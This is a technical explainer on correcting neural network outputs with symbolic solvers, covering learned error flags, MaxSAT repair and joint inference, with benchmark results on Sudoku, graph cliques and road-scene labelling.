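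Suppose each cell in the top row has a 0.2 probability of being flagged, and that training draws flags at random from these probabilities, as REINFORCE normally does. A trial that flags only the third cell has a gain of 13, so it pushes that cell's flag score up by 13 × (1 − 0.2) = 10.4 and the scores of the other three cells in the row down by 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 each. A trial that flags only the second cell is equally likely, but its gain is 1, so it pushes that cell's score up by only 0.8 and the other three down by 0.2 each. After one trial of each kind, the net push is 10.2 upwards on the third cell's score and 1.8 downwards on the second cell's.

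The consistency gain has a loophole. Removing digits can never create a duplicate, so flagging the third cell along with every other cell also earns the full gain of 13. The solver would then have an empty grid, which it could complete in 288 valid ways, with no information about which one is right. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues add a second penalty, the size loss:

size loss = max(0, C − average probability of keeping a symbol)²

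Hu and colleagues usually set C, which ranges from 0 to 1, to 0.8. If the network keeps at least 80% of the symbols on average, the penalty is zero. At 70% it is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. On a full Sudoku grid, this allows about 16 flags without a penalty. The limit is soft, so the network can flag more cells in a bad grid if the gain outweighs the penalty. Hu and colleagues give speed as their reason for the size loss, since the solver usually takes longer when it has more blanks to fill.

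The full training loss adds these two terms to an ordinary loss on labelled examples:

total loss = label loss + α × consistency loss + β × size loss

α and β are both 1, and Hu and colleagues found that changing them made little difference. The label loss needs correct answers, but the other two losses need only the rules, so the system can also compute them on unlabelled examples. When Hu and colleagues removed the labels from 18,000 of their 20,000 training grids, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

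The remaining 2,000 labels still matter because a raw prediction that is valid but wrong has no duplicates to remove, so the gain is zero whatever the flags are. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analyse a simplified form of abductive learning that gets rules and known outcomes but no labels for individual symbols. They prove that training can settle on a wrong set of labels that fits all the rules, and that later changes to the training procedure may not correct this. Their model has no reflection layer, but a reward based only on the rules also cannot distinguish between two valid grids.

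### Why low confidence is a poor flag

A network already produces a confidence for each symbol, so it can flag the symbols with the lowest confidence without any extra training. Hu and colleagues tested this on handwritten Sudokus by keeping the 80% of symbols with the highest confidence and sending the rest to the solver. This caught about 83% of the network's errors, compared with 99% for the reflection layer, and often left the solver with a puzzle that had no solution.

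Confidence can be a poor guide to which outputs to blank, partly because it scores each symbol separately, while a broken rule involves several symbols. Suppose a network fills a row whose digits must all differ with 1, 2, 2, 4, at confidences of 0.70, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. Each 2 is plausible on its own, but the row can't contain both. A threshold that blanks only the least confident cell removes the 4, which was correct, and leaves both 2s, so the solver can't complete the row.

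A fixed threshold also blanks the same share of every grid. On a full Sudoku, the 80% rule blanks about 16 cells whether the grid is perfect or has 30 wrong cells. Keeping fewer cells catches more errors but gives the solver more work.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one Sudoku in which the network made several mistakes, including one in the cell at row 3, column 3. The confidence method flagged some correct cells, including the one in the top left corner. The researchers found a number of solutions in the dataset with a 4 at row 3, column 3 and a 7 in the top left corner. No rule of Sudoku links a 4 in one cell to a 7 in the other, but the network had probably learned the pattern, so an error in one cell lowered its confidence in the other. The reflection layer's flags on the same grid mostly fell on cells that had a duplicate in their row, column or box. This is a single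 example, and the link to the dataset is the researchers' interpretation, but it shows how confidence can track patterns in the data that have nothing to do with the rules.

Confidence is more useful for weighting outputs than for flagging them. Given the same four confidences, a weighted MaxSAT solver would leave the 4 alone, because changing it doesn't remove the duplicate. It would change one of the 2s instead. If the network gave the digit 3 the same probability in both cells, the solver would change the less confident 2, which is the one the network got wrong. The solver compares confidences only among changes that satisfy the rules, while a threshold flags outputs before any rules are checked.

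Researchers who use networks to speed up integer programming face the same problem. The network predicts the values of many variables, and the solver accepts some of the predictions as fixed and works out the rest. *SHSP* (2026) masks predictions according to their confidence. It found that masking alone didn't reliably help and sometimes made results slightly worse, because it discarded the information in the masked predictions. Masking followed by a step that repaired the masked values worked best on every dataset. *Apollo-MILP* (2025) instead compares the network's prediction with a second, reference solution and fixes only the variables on which the two agree. It proves that, under certain conditions, the values it fixes are more likely to be right than those chosen from either source alone. Checking for agreement would help much less if the two sources tended to make the same mistakes.

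### When a flag is missed

Flagging a correct symbol usually does little harm, because the solver can often recover its value from the surrounding symbols, but failing to flag a wrong one can ruin the whole output. In the 4×4 example, if only the second cell is flagged, the solver has to keep the wrong 2 in the third cell. That 2 conflicts with another in its column and another in its box, so no assignment fits. Hu and colleagues' output rule does not cover this case, because it assumes that abduction finds a value for every flagged position.

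If the flags catch 99% of errors and the misses are independent, the chance of catching every error in a grid with ten errors is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The roughly 10% chance of missing at least one is a reason to set C lower and flag more cells. Hu and colleagues found that lowering C from 0.9 to 0.7 raised accuracy but made the solver take longer.

Flagging more cells is also risky, because with enough blanks the solver can build a valid grid around a wrong symbol. Suppose the flags in the 4×4 example cover every cell containing a 2 or a 3 except the wrong one. The remaining 1s and 4s fit two grids, the correct one and a copy with all the 2s and 3s swapped. The wrong 2 rules out the correct grid, so the solver returns the swapped one. The raw prediction had one wrong cell out of 16. The solver's output has eight, but it obeys every rule and the system reports no problem.

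The case with no solution is at least easy to detect. To guarantee a consistent output, the system then needs a fallback that lets the solver override unflagged symbols. The simplest fallback is to drop all of these symbols and solve again using the rules alone. This always gives a valid output if the rules can be satisfied, but it throws away everything the network got right.

A better fallback discards only the symbols involved in the conflict. When a SAT solver finds no solution, it can return an unsatisfiable core, which here is a set of kept symbols that cannot all be correct. The system blanks those symbols and tries again. In the example, the core might be the 2 in the third cell of the top row and the 2 at the bottom of the same column. With both of them blank, as well as the second cell, the remaining digits allow only one completion of the grid, which is the correct one.

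If the true output obeys the rules, this repair takes at most as many rounds as there were missed errors. The correct symbols are then together consistent with the rules, so every core contains at least one wrong symbol, and blanking the whole core removes at least one missed error. If the rules are wrong and exclude the true output, a core may consist entirely of correct symbols, and this limit no longer holds. The process still ends as long as some assignment satisfies the rules, because every round leaves fewer symbols to blank.

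*Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) uses this kind of repair to assign trains to platforms. A trained model fixes some of the trains' routes in advance to make the problem smaller. If the fixed routes are incompatible with the operating rules, the solver identifies a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and a separate optimisation step decides which of the routes involved to release. The operating rules always stay in force. The repair takes at most as many rounds as there are fixed routes, provided that every conflict involves at least one of those routes.

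The other kind of fallback uses MaxSAT. The unflagged symbols become soft clauses, and the solver keeps as many of them as the rules allow. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà, 2026) uses no learned flags. A model that takes both images and text proposes digits for a Sudoku, and each proposal becomes a soft clause of equal weight. The solver finds the largest set of proposals that is consistent with the rules. The system then sends the rejected proposals back to the model, as text and as marks on the image, for another attempt.

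On the 4×4 grid, this method finds the error without training. The solver can keep 15 of the 16 digits only by rejecting the wrong 2, because removing any other single digit leaves a duplicate. The method would be less reliable if the network had made many mistakes that were consistent with one another, since the largest consistent set could then include them. Equal weights also don't reflect the network's confidence, so with only the row rule, the solver would have no reason to keep one 2 over the other. A system could combine the two methods by giving flagged symbols no weight and unflagged symbols their log-odds. An error that was not flagged would then add a penalty to the right answer without ruling it out.

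## How well does correction work on Sudoku and graph problems?

Sudoku is the usual test for these methods because one wrong cell spoils the whole answer and a short program can check the result. Hu and colleagues trained their flagging method, ABL-Refl, on 20,000 typed 9×9 puzzles and tested it on 1,000 others, counting a puzzle as solved only if every cell was correct. The network solved 55.6% of the test puzzles alone and 97.4% with error flags and a SAT solver.

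With the same amount of training data, three rival methods solved between 73% and 77% of puzzles. The recurrent relational network (RRN), in which cells exchange messages over many rounds, solved 73.1%, and adding a training penalty for breaking the rules raised that to 76.5%. SATNet, which learns the rules from examples, solved 74.1%. Correction at inference improved a simpler network by about 42 points, compared with the RRN's gain of about 3 points from the training penalty.

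The competing methods can do better with more data. Slides published by INRAE, a French public research institute, list 96.6% for the RRN on boards with only 17 printed digits, the fewest a proper Sudoku can have, after training on 180,000 puzzles. Hu and colleagues' comparison is therefore good evidence that correction can make up for a small network and a small training set, but weaker evidence that correction beats the best a network can do alone.

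### Typed puzzles don't need the network

MiniSAT, the SAT solver inside ABL-Refl, solved all 1,000 typed puzzles alone, so every failure of the combined system comes from errors in the network's digits or flags. When Hu and colleagues lowered the setting C from 0.8 to 0.7, the network passed more cells to the solver and accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.1%.

On typed puzzles, the network can only save time, and how much it saves depends on the solver. It cut total time by about 4% with MiniSAT and by about 70% with a much slower solver written in Prolog. A network is useful when the solver is slow or when the system has to perceive its input, as with handwriting or photographs, but not for typed Sudoku with a modern SAT solver.

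### How SATNet learns the rules

ABL-Refl uses rules that people wrote, whereas the network layer in *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) must learn the rules from solved puzzles. The layer is an approximate MaxSAT solver whose clauses are a table of trainable weights.

SATNet represents each true/false variable as an arrow of length one so that training can pass through the solver. A separate fixed arrow marks the direction of "true". A variable is true if its arrow points in that direction and false if it points the opposite way. At a right angle, its probability of being true is 0.5, and at 60 degrees it is two thirds.

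The printed digits fix some of the vectors. The layer then turns each remaining vector to the direction that best satisfies the clauses, given the others, and repeats this until the vectors stop changing. A small change in the clause weights usually moves the vectors only slightly, so training can trace an error in the final grid back to the clauses that caused it.

After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, solved at most 15.1% when trained on the same examples. SATNet did just as well when Wang and colleagues scrambled the positions of the inputs, so it didn't rely on the layout of the grid. The boards were fairly easy, though, with about 36 printed digits on average. SATNet scored about 86% on boards with 17 printed digits, according to INRAE's slides.

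SATNet doesn't guarantee a consistent grid, because its learned clauses may be wrong and it satisfies them only approximately. Cornelio and colleagues found that NASR's mask network and exact solver improved SATNet's results on handwritten boards, sometimes substantially.

### Why small reading errors ruin a board

In visual Sudoku, each cell is an image of a handwritten digit, and a zero marks a blank. The simplest system reads every image and passes the digits to a solver, which treats them as correct. When Hu and colleagues tested this system with a classifier that read 99.6% of digits correctly, it solved only 67.8% of the boards.

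In *Sudoku Assistant*, Berden and Guns describe a phone app that scans printed puzzles, and they explain how reading errors add up across a puzzle. A reader that is right 99% of the time on each cell has a 44% chance of reading all 81 cells correctly (0.99^81), and a single misreading almost always leads to a wrong solution or to none. Hu and colleagues' reader is right 99.6% of the time on each cell, so the same calculation gives 72%, which is close to what they measured.

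ABL-Refl solved 77.8% of these boards when it learned to read digits and solve puzzles together, compared with 63.5% for SATNet. Pretraining the digit reader on images raised ABL-Refl's accuracy to 93.5% without any change to the flags or the solver, so much of the difficulty was in reading the digits.

### Recovering from a misread digit

A solver can correct a neural network's misreadings if it receives the network's probabilities instead of the network's top choices. Mulamba and colleagues do this by searching for the most probable valid grid, an approach called joint inference.

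Berden and Guns give an example in which the reader's first choice is a 2 for two cells in the same column. Suppose it gives the upper cell a probability of 0.95 for a 2 and 0.03 for a 7, and the lower cell 0.60 for a 2 and 0.35 for a 3. Reading the cells as 2 and 3 has a probability of 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33, while reading them as 7 and 2 has a probability of 0.03 × 0.60, or about 0.02. The solver chooses 2 and 3 if the rest of the board allows it. If the 3 clashes with another printed digit, the solver compares the remaining options, including changing that other digit, by their probability over the whole board.

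The app also uses the fact that a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution. The most probable digits may contain no duplicates and still allow more than one solution, or none. In either case the digit reader must have made a mistake, so the app looks for another reading.

With joint inference, Mulamba and colleagues' system solved 92.9% of boards, compared with at most 16% when the solver had to accept the digit reader's top choice every time. Joint inference can also exceed a limit that Wang and colleagues calculated for SATNet. They assumed a reader with 99.2% accuracy and an average of 36.2 printed digits per board, so even a perfect solver could solve only 0.992^36.2, or 74.7%, of boards. That limit holds only if no later step can revise the reader's digits.

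The table compares published results on SATNet's handwritten boards. Some of the figures come from *CLR-DRNets* (Bai, Chen and Gomes, 2021), which compared several systems, including a different digit reader with a SAT solver.

| System | Boards solved | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 63.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Digit reader, then SAT solver | 67.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| Digit reader, then SAT solver | 82.1% | Bai and colleagues |
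| Joint inference | 92.9% | Bai and colleagues |
| ABL-Refl, pretrained reader | 93.5% | Hu and colleagues |
| Joint inference, calibrated | 99.6% | Bai and colleagues |

The figure in the last row is somewhat uncertain, because Mulamba and colleagues' own experiment with calibrated probabilities gave 94.3%. The higher figure may come from a version that also requires a unique solution. With either figure, joint inference does about as well as error flags or better, although the experiments used different digit readers. It is also simpler, since it needs no solved boards for training and no network to place the flags. Error flags, however, leave the solver a smaller problem.

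### Which flags catch the errors

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which cells to blank, using the same digit reader, rules and solver for each. They measured the share of the network's errors that each method flagged and the share of boards that were correct after solving.

| Way of flagging | Errors caught | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-confidence 20% of cells | 82.6% | 64.3% |
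| NASR's separate mask network | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| ABL-Refl's error flags | 99.0% | 93.5% |

One missed error is usually enough to make a board's solution wrong, so a small difference in errors caught leads to a large difference in boards solved. NASR missed about 4% of the errors and failed on 17% of the boards, while ABL-Refl missed about 1% and failed on 6.5%. The original abductive learning search hadn't finished after an hour.

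Confidence remained the least effective way to choose which cells to blank at every threshold Hu and colleagues tried. Blanking the least confident 40% of cells removed 93.2% of the errors, but the system solved only 77.2% of the boards. ABL-Refl solved 91.2% with C at 0.9, which penalizes it for flagging more than about 10% of cells.

Hu and colleagues ran NASR themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better. The 11-point gap between the two methods is larger than the variation between runs, about 3 to 4 points for each. In 2023, Cornelio and colleagues reported that NASR outperformed the state of the art on visual Sudoku. In their experiments, it beat SATNet, a digit reader followed by a solver, and a system that combines a network with a logic program. It was also more robust to image noise than the digit reader with a solver.

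### Photographs gain much less

NASR improved results much less on photographs, where the rules limit which kinds of object each relation can connect. Cornelio and colleagues report that correction improved the predicted relations by 1% to 2%.

The rules limited NASR more than the mask network did. Cornelio and colleagues also ran a probabilistic solver on all of the neural network's output, which is too slow for practical use but shows how much the rules could help. NASR achieved most of that improvement. The rules could not correct the network's remaining errors. For example, a rule may exclude "table wearing shirt", but it doesn't settle whether a man is wearing a shirt or holding it, because both are possible.

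### Cliques and independent sets

Hu and colleagues also tested ABL-Refl on finding the largest clique in a graph. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and a clique is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another. The network marks each node as in or out of the clique, and the knowledge base requires a link between every pair of nodes marked as in.

The rules for a clique don't determine the answer, because even a single node satisfies them. Hu and colleagues therefore gave larger cliques a higher consistency score and replaced the SAT solver with Gurobi, a program that can search for the best valid output, not just any valid one.

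Each method's score is the size of the clique it found divided by the size of the largest clique in the graph. ABL-Refl scored between 0.979 and 0.991 on four collections of graphs from chemistry, biology and social networks, while two neural methods scored between 0.781 and 0.961. The gap was widest on the collection with the largest graphs, which had 74 nodes and 2,457 links on average. There ABL-Refl scored 0.982 and the better of the two neural methods scored 0.852.

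The researchers then reversed the task and looked for the largest set of nodes with no links between them. ABL-Refl scored between 0.954 and 0.986, while the neural methods scored as low as 0.392. The switch required little more than changing the rules and the score.

These scores are not comparable with the Sudoku results. Finding a clique of nine nodes when the largest has ten scores 0.9, but exact-match accuracy would count it as a failure. An error that the flags miss also does less damage here, because the solver can still build a valid but smaller clique around a node that the network wrongly keeps.

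Scoring requires the true size of the largest clique, so some exact method must have solved every test graph. As with typed Sudoku, the network could at most save time on graphs of this size. Hu and colleagues compared ABL-Refl only with neural methods on these tasks, so the results don't show whether it would be faster than Gurobi alone.

### Networks that solve Sudoku without a solver

Since 2025, several networks have approached or exceeded ABL-Refl's accuracy on typed Sudoku without calling a solver. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style language model to write out its solution one move at a time. The model first fills every cell that simple rules settle. When it gets stuck, it guesses a digit and continues. If the guess leads to a contradiction, it writes a "dead end"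 marker, returns to the guess and tries another digit.

This model solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles. A second version makes only one guess and starts again if that guess doesn't lead to a full solution. It solved 99.8%, because almost every random Sudoku can be solved with simple rules after one well-chosen guess. Giannoulis and colleagues trained this version only on successful attempts, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat wrong guesses.

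Much like a SAT solver, the method guesses, works out the consequences and backtracks. But it uses the solver's work in training instead, since the first model learned from examples generated by an ordinary search program.

Many recent networks are tested on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of 422,786 puzzles that includes some of the hardest known. According to *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), networks trained on 1,000 puzzles from its training set solve between 55.0% and 98.75% of the test puzzles. The successful designs all revise their answer many times. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared networks on 500 of the test puzzles and found that single-pass networks solved almost none, while two that repeat their computation solved about half.

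Running a network more times on each puzzle can raise accuracy further, but it takes more computation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites one network that reached 94.2% after training on 1,000 puzzles, but ran up to 35,000 times for each test puzzle. Another reached 97.5% after training on 3.8 million. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) describes a network with 105,000 weights that solved 85.7% of a different set of hard boards. Its accuracy rose to 99.3% when it processed 1,024 views of each board and selected one answer. A generic constraint solver solves a typed Sudoku in milliseconds, so these networks are interesting mainly as tests of what networks can learn.

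Handwritten boards allow a fairer comparison, because the solver needs a network to read the digits. Bai and colleagues' system learns from the rules of Sudoku without seeing any solutions, and keeps adjusting its weights on each test board until the grid is valid. It solved 99.6% of SATNet's boards, the same as the best figure for joint inference. On boards with 17 given digits it solved 88%, while their digit reader combined with a SAT solver solved 91.8%. Bai and colleagues explain that with so few digits to read, the reader usually gets them all right.

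*AS2* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) instead puts the rules in the training loss. For each group of cells that must hold different digits, it multiplies a cell's probability for a digit by the chance that no other cell in the group has that digit. It then penalizes the squared difference between the result and the original probability. Suppose only two cells in a row could hold a 2, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The first becomes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the second 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Each falls by 0.54, so the penalty is 2 × 0.54², or about 0.58. If the probabilities were 1 and 0, the penalty would be zero.

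AS2 got 99.89% of cells right on 1,000 handwritten boards. A final step then chose digits greedily under the rules, and all 1,000 grids were consistent. AbdAlmageed presents this as better than the 99.4% of boards solved by a later version of Mulamba and colleagues' joint inference, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a consistent grid is correct only if it also keeps the puzzle's given digits. Before the final step, about 89 of the 81,000 cells were wrong, which could have spoiled up to 89 boards.

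### When the boards get harder

A network's accuracy can fall sharply when the test boards differ from the training boards. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, tested a Transformer that reads and solves handwritten boards without a solver. It solved 90.5% of boards like those it had trained on, which had 31 to 42 given digits, but 21.3% of boards with 17 to 34. INRAE's slides show a larger drop for a diffusion model, which fills the grid by gradually removing noise. It solved at least 99% of boards with about 34 given digits and 0.2% of those with 17.

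Training on a wider range of puzzles prevents some failures. The RRN solved 79.3% of random boards when Giannoulis and colleagues trained it on its original dataset, and 92.4% when they trained it on random boards. Their own model, trained on random boards, solved 99.4% of the RRN's original test set.

Another remedy is to have the network learn the rules and leave the solving to an exact solver. Li and colleagues' system, trained on handwritten boards and their solutions, recovered exactly the 324 constraints that define Sudoku and passed them to a MaxSAT solver. It solved 95.5% of the easier boards and 93.9% of the harder ones. SATNet solved none once the training labels no longer revealed the printed digits.

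For typed puzzles, *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on hard boards. Its network learns which pairs of digits can't appear together, without calling a solver during training, and an exact solver uses those pairs at inference. *The Lagrangian Brain* gets the rules by counting patterns in 1,000 solved grids and finding those that never vary. This gives 243 statements that a digit appears exactly once in a row, column or box, and 7,290 forbidden pairs. The system separately learned the extra diagonal rules of a Sudoku variant, then solved all 200 puzzles of that variant.

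### What a check can certify

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kong, Zhang and Liu argue that high accuracy is not enough where rules are strict and checking takes little computation. They write that neural solvers still break rules on unfamiliar inputs, even when their confidence is high. Accuracy is an average over many puzzles, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. They want networks to guide the solver's search and turn images into symbols, and symbolic methods to verify the result.

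For typed Sudoku, the argument supports a checker more than a solver. A few lines of code can confirm that a grid keeps the printed digits and has no duplicates in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Since a proper puzzle has one solution, any grid that passes is correct. A system could accept the 99% or so of grids that pass and send only the rest to a solver.

On handwritten boards the same check is weaker, because it can only compare the grid with the digits as the network read them. For cliques, a checker can quickly confirm that every pair of nodes in a set is linked, but showing that no larger clique exists generally takes an exact search, so a checker can't replace the solver.

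## Does obeying the rules make predictions more accurate?

On typed Sudoku, correction raised the share of solved puzzles by about 42 points, but a Sudoku has only one answer that obeys the rules. Most knowledge bases allow many answers, and then the effect depends on how accuracy is measured. Correction with sound rules can't lower the share of predictions whose labels are all right, but it can lower the share of individual labels that are right.

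### Why a completely right prediction survives

If a raw prediction obeys every rule, the solver leaves it unchanged, because no other valid output is more probable. So correction can't introduce errors into a completely correct prediction, as long as the true answer obeys the rules.

This is why Ledaguenel and colleagues can guarantee that correction never lowers exact-match accuracy. It also shows where any gain must come from:

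accuracy after = accuracy before + share of inputs whose raw prediction broke a rule and whose repair is completely right

Suppose a network gets 700 of 1,000 inputs completely right. Another 100 predictions are wrong but obey the rules, and 200 break a rule. The solver changes only those 200. If it gets 60 of them completely right, accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. No solver could raise it above 90%, because the 100 wrong predictions that obey the rules stay unchanged.

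The proof assumes that every true answer obeys the rules. If the knowledge base said that pedestrians cross only at crossings, the solver would have to change a correct label for someone crossing elsewhere. The loss in accuracy can't exceed the share of true answers that break a rule, so a rule with rare exceptions may still help overall. The assumption holds for the road scenes because Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every labelled box in the dataset obeyed, but new footage may include behaviour that breaks those rules.

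The proof also compares a corrected network only with the same network before correction, so it doesn't show that a corrected network is more accurate than a different one, such as a network that learned the rules in training.

The proof assumes that the solver finds the most probable valid output, but it only needs the solver to leave valid predictions unchanged. In weighted MaxSAT, a raw prediction that obeys the rules has a penalty of zero. If all the weights are positive, every other output has a higher penalty, so the solver keeps the raw prediction even if the weights are poor. Konathala and colleagues' layer, which fixes one label at a time, also keeps a valid prediction, because the rules allow the network's top choice at every step.

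Error flags don't give the same protection. Even if the network fills the earlier 4×4 grid correctly, flags on every 2 and 3 could lead the solver to return the grid with those digits swapped. A solver that stops early could also replace a right answer with a worse one. A system can avoid both problems by checking the raw prediction first and calling the solver only if that prediction breaks a rule.

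### How one wrong label becomes two

Suppose a network labels photographs, and the knowledge base says that every dog is an animal. For a picture of a shaggy rug, the network gives "dog" 0.9 and "animal" 0.4. The raw prediction is "dog, not animal", which has one error and breaks the rule. Three outputs obey it:

| Valid output | Probability | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| dog and animal | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 2 |
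| neither | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0 |
| animal, not dog | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 |

The solver returns "dog and animal", so the number of wrong labels rises from one to two. Exact-match accuracy doesn't change, because the prediction was wrong before and is still wrong.

A confident mistake can cause many more errors if the wrong label implies many others. Suppose "terrier" has a score of 0.9 and implies ten broader categories, each with a score of 0.45. The penalty for dropping "terrier" is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, while the penalty for adding all ten categories is 10 × log(0.55/0.45), or about 2.0, so the solver adds them. If the picture shows a rug, the output now has eleven wrong labels instead of one.

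A solver that changes as few labels as possible can't do this much damage. If the raw prediction has k wrong labels, the true answer is k changes away, so the nearest valid output is at most k changes away. At worst, all those changes are mistakes, and the corrected output has 2k wrong labels. This limits the damage on any single input, but the solver ignores the network's confidence, which can matter more on real data.

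If the network's probabilities are accurate, correction reduces the number of wrong labels on average. In the example with the dog and the rug, the three outputs that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.46. Averaged over those three, weighted by probability, the raw prediction has about 1.09 wrong labels and the corrected one has about 0.35. The rug picture is one of the less likely cases, in which the network was confidently wrong.

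*Inference With Classifiers* (Punyakanok, 2005), a doctoral thesis on language processing, points out that constraints necessarily make the output more coherent but don't guarantee more accurate individual labels. The thesis proves that constraints can't reduce per-label accuracy under a certain condition, and its experiments suggest that they can help even when that condition doesn't fully hold.

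### The probability of the true answer

Correction can also help in a way that doesn't show up in a count of labels. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the true answer. If the true answer obeys the rules, then excluding the invalid outputs and rescaling the rest divides P by the total probability of the valid outputs. So:

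loss after = loss before + log P(valid outputs)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the loss can't rise. In the rug example, the true answer, "neither", had a probability of 0.06. Given the rule, its probability is 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13, and the loss falls from 2.81 to 2.04. The probability of the true answer more than doubled, even though the solver's answer got worse. To use this improvement, a system needs the probabilities of the valid outputs, which a MaxSAT solver doesn't calculate.

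Wang, He and colleagues (2023) prove this result in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* and extend it to rules that are sometimes wrong. Such a rule should be a soft constraint, since a hard one would give some true answers a probability of zero. One can subtract a penalty μ from the log-score of every output that breaks the rule. In MaxSAT, the rule becomes a soft clause of weight μ.

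Let V be the average probability that the network gives to rule-breaking outputs, and let N be the share of true answers that break the rule. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* shows that some penalty lowers the average loss if and only if V is greater than N. In other words, the network must break the rule more often than the world does. The reduction in the loss is at least

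V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μN

Suppose V is 10% and N is 2%. The lower bound on the reduction in loss is then largest at a penalty of μ = log 5, or about 1.6, where the loss falls by at least 0.048. The bound stays positive up to a penalty of about 4.97. Above that, an improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the loss grows without limit as the penalty does.

*ILP CCM Tutorial NAACL10* (2010), a set of teaching slides on adding constraints to language models of that time, suggests setting the penalty by counting how often the training data break the rule and taking the log-odds that an example obeys it. If 2% of examples break the rule, the penalty is log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, which is still inside the safe range. Even a well-chosen penalty may not raise accuracy on whole predictions, because the theorem concerns the average loss.

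### Small gains on road scenes

The road scenes are a good test because the networks' predictions needed so much correction. The share of predictions that broke a rule ranged from just over 90% at a threshold of 0.1 to 99% at 0.9, and a typical prediction broke about two rules. Since every true label set obeys the rules, each prediction that broke one had at least one wrong label.

Giunchiglia and colleagues reported mean average precision, the standard metric for detecting objects and actions, rather than exact-match accuracy. For each label, it ranks the predicted boxes by the network's score and measures how consistently the boxes that really have the label come first. A predicted box must also overlap a true one enough that the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.5 in one version of the metric and 0.75 in a stricter one.

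The experiments compared ten versions of each of six networks: the original, three with a penalty in the training loss, three with correction by a MaxSAT solver, and three with both. The table gives the scores, out of 100, at the looser overlap threshold. The penalty columns use the type of penalty that ranked best at that threshold.

| Network | Original | Fewest labels changed | Weighted changes | Penalty in training | Penalty and weighted changes |
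|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.57 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.03 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.63 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.47 | 28.56 |
| Average | 29.57 | 29.30 | 29.64 | 30.25 | 30.35 |

Changing as few labels as possible lowered the score of every network at both overlap thresholds. Weighting each change by the label's average precision and the network's confidence never lowered the score, but raised it by only 0.07 points on average, and by 0.05 at the stricter threshold.

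Even these small gains may be overstated. The corrections depend on the threshold at which a label counts as true, and the researchers reported the best result from nine thresholds for each corrected network. The original network's score doesn't depend on that threshold, so they had only one result to report for it. They chose the strength of each training penalty in the same way, from three values. The finding that weighted correction never lowers the score therefore applies only with a well-chosen threshold.

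The effect is so small partly because the score is based on ranking. Average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while a flipped label ends up just past the threshold, in the middle. The score also counts boxes that the network missed or misplaced, which rules about labels can't fix. Removing every contradiction from the output can help the software that steers the car a lot, even if this score hardly changes.

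The training penalty raised scores by about 0.7 points on average at the looser threshold, roughly ten times as much as weighted correction, but it was less reliable. It lowered SlowFast's score, and at the stricter threshold it lowered the scores of three of the six networks. Each penalty also requires retraining, whose result varies by chance, and the researchers give one score per version, with no range over repeated runs.

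Combining a penalty with correction gave the best average rank of the ten versions at both thresholds. That rank was 2.83 at the looser threshold and 3.17 at the stricter one, compared with 7.08 and 6.67 for the original networks. The best type of penalty was different at each threshold, so someone starting a new project wouldn't know in advance which to use. In the combined versions, nearly all of the gain came from the penalty, while the solver made the predictions consistent with the rules.

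### Why a penalty leaves violations behind

A training penalty has to turn each rule into a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's scores. Giunchiglia and colleagues used three standard forms of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, if the network scores red at 0.80 and green at 0.55, "not red" is true to degree 0.20 and "not green" to degree 0.45. For the rule "not red, or not green", Gödel logic takes the larger of the two, 0.45. Łukasiewicz logic adds them, up to a maximum of 1, and gives 0.65. Product logic gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.56. The penalty is 1 minus the rule's degree of truth, which is 0.55, 0.35 and 0.44 respectively.

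The Łukasiewicz form, which did best at the looser threshold, can give zero penalty to a prediction that breaks a rule. For example, one rule requires every box to contain at least one of ten kinds of road user or traffic light. If the network gives each of the ten a score of 0.1, the scores add up to 1, so the rule counts as completely true and the penalty is zero. But every score is far below a threshold of 0.5, so the prediction includes none of the ten labels and breaks the rule.

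Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, close this gap by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before checking the rules. All ten scores of 0.1 become 0, and the clause counts as broken. Rounding normally stops training, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes the rounded value. A straight-through estimator avoids this problem. It computes the loss from the rounded values, but works out the weight updates as if the rounding hadn't happened.

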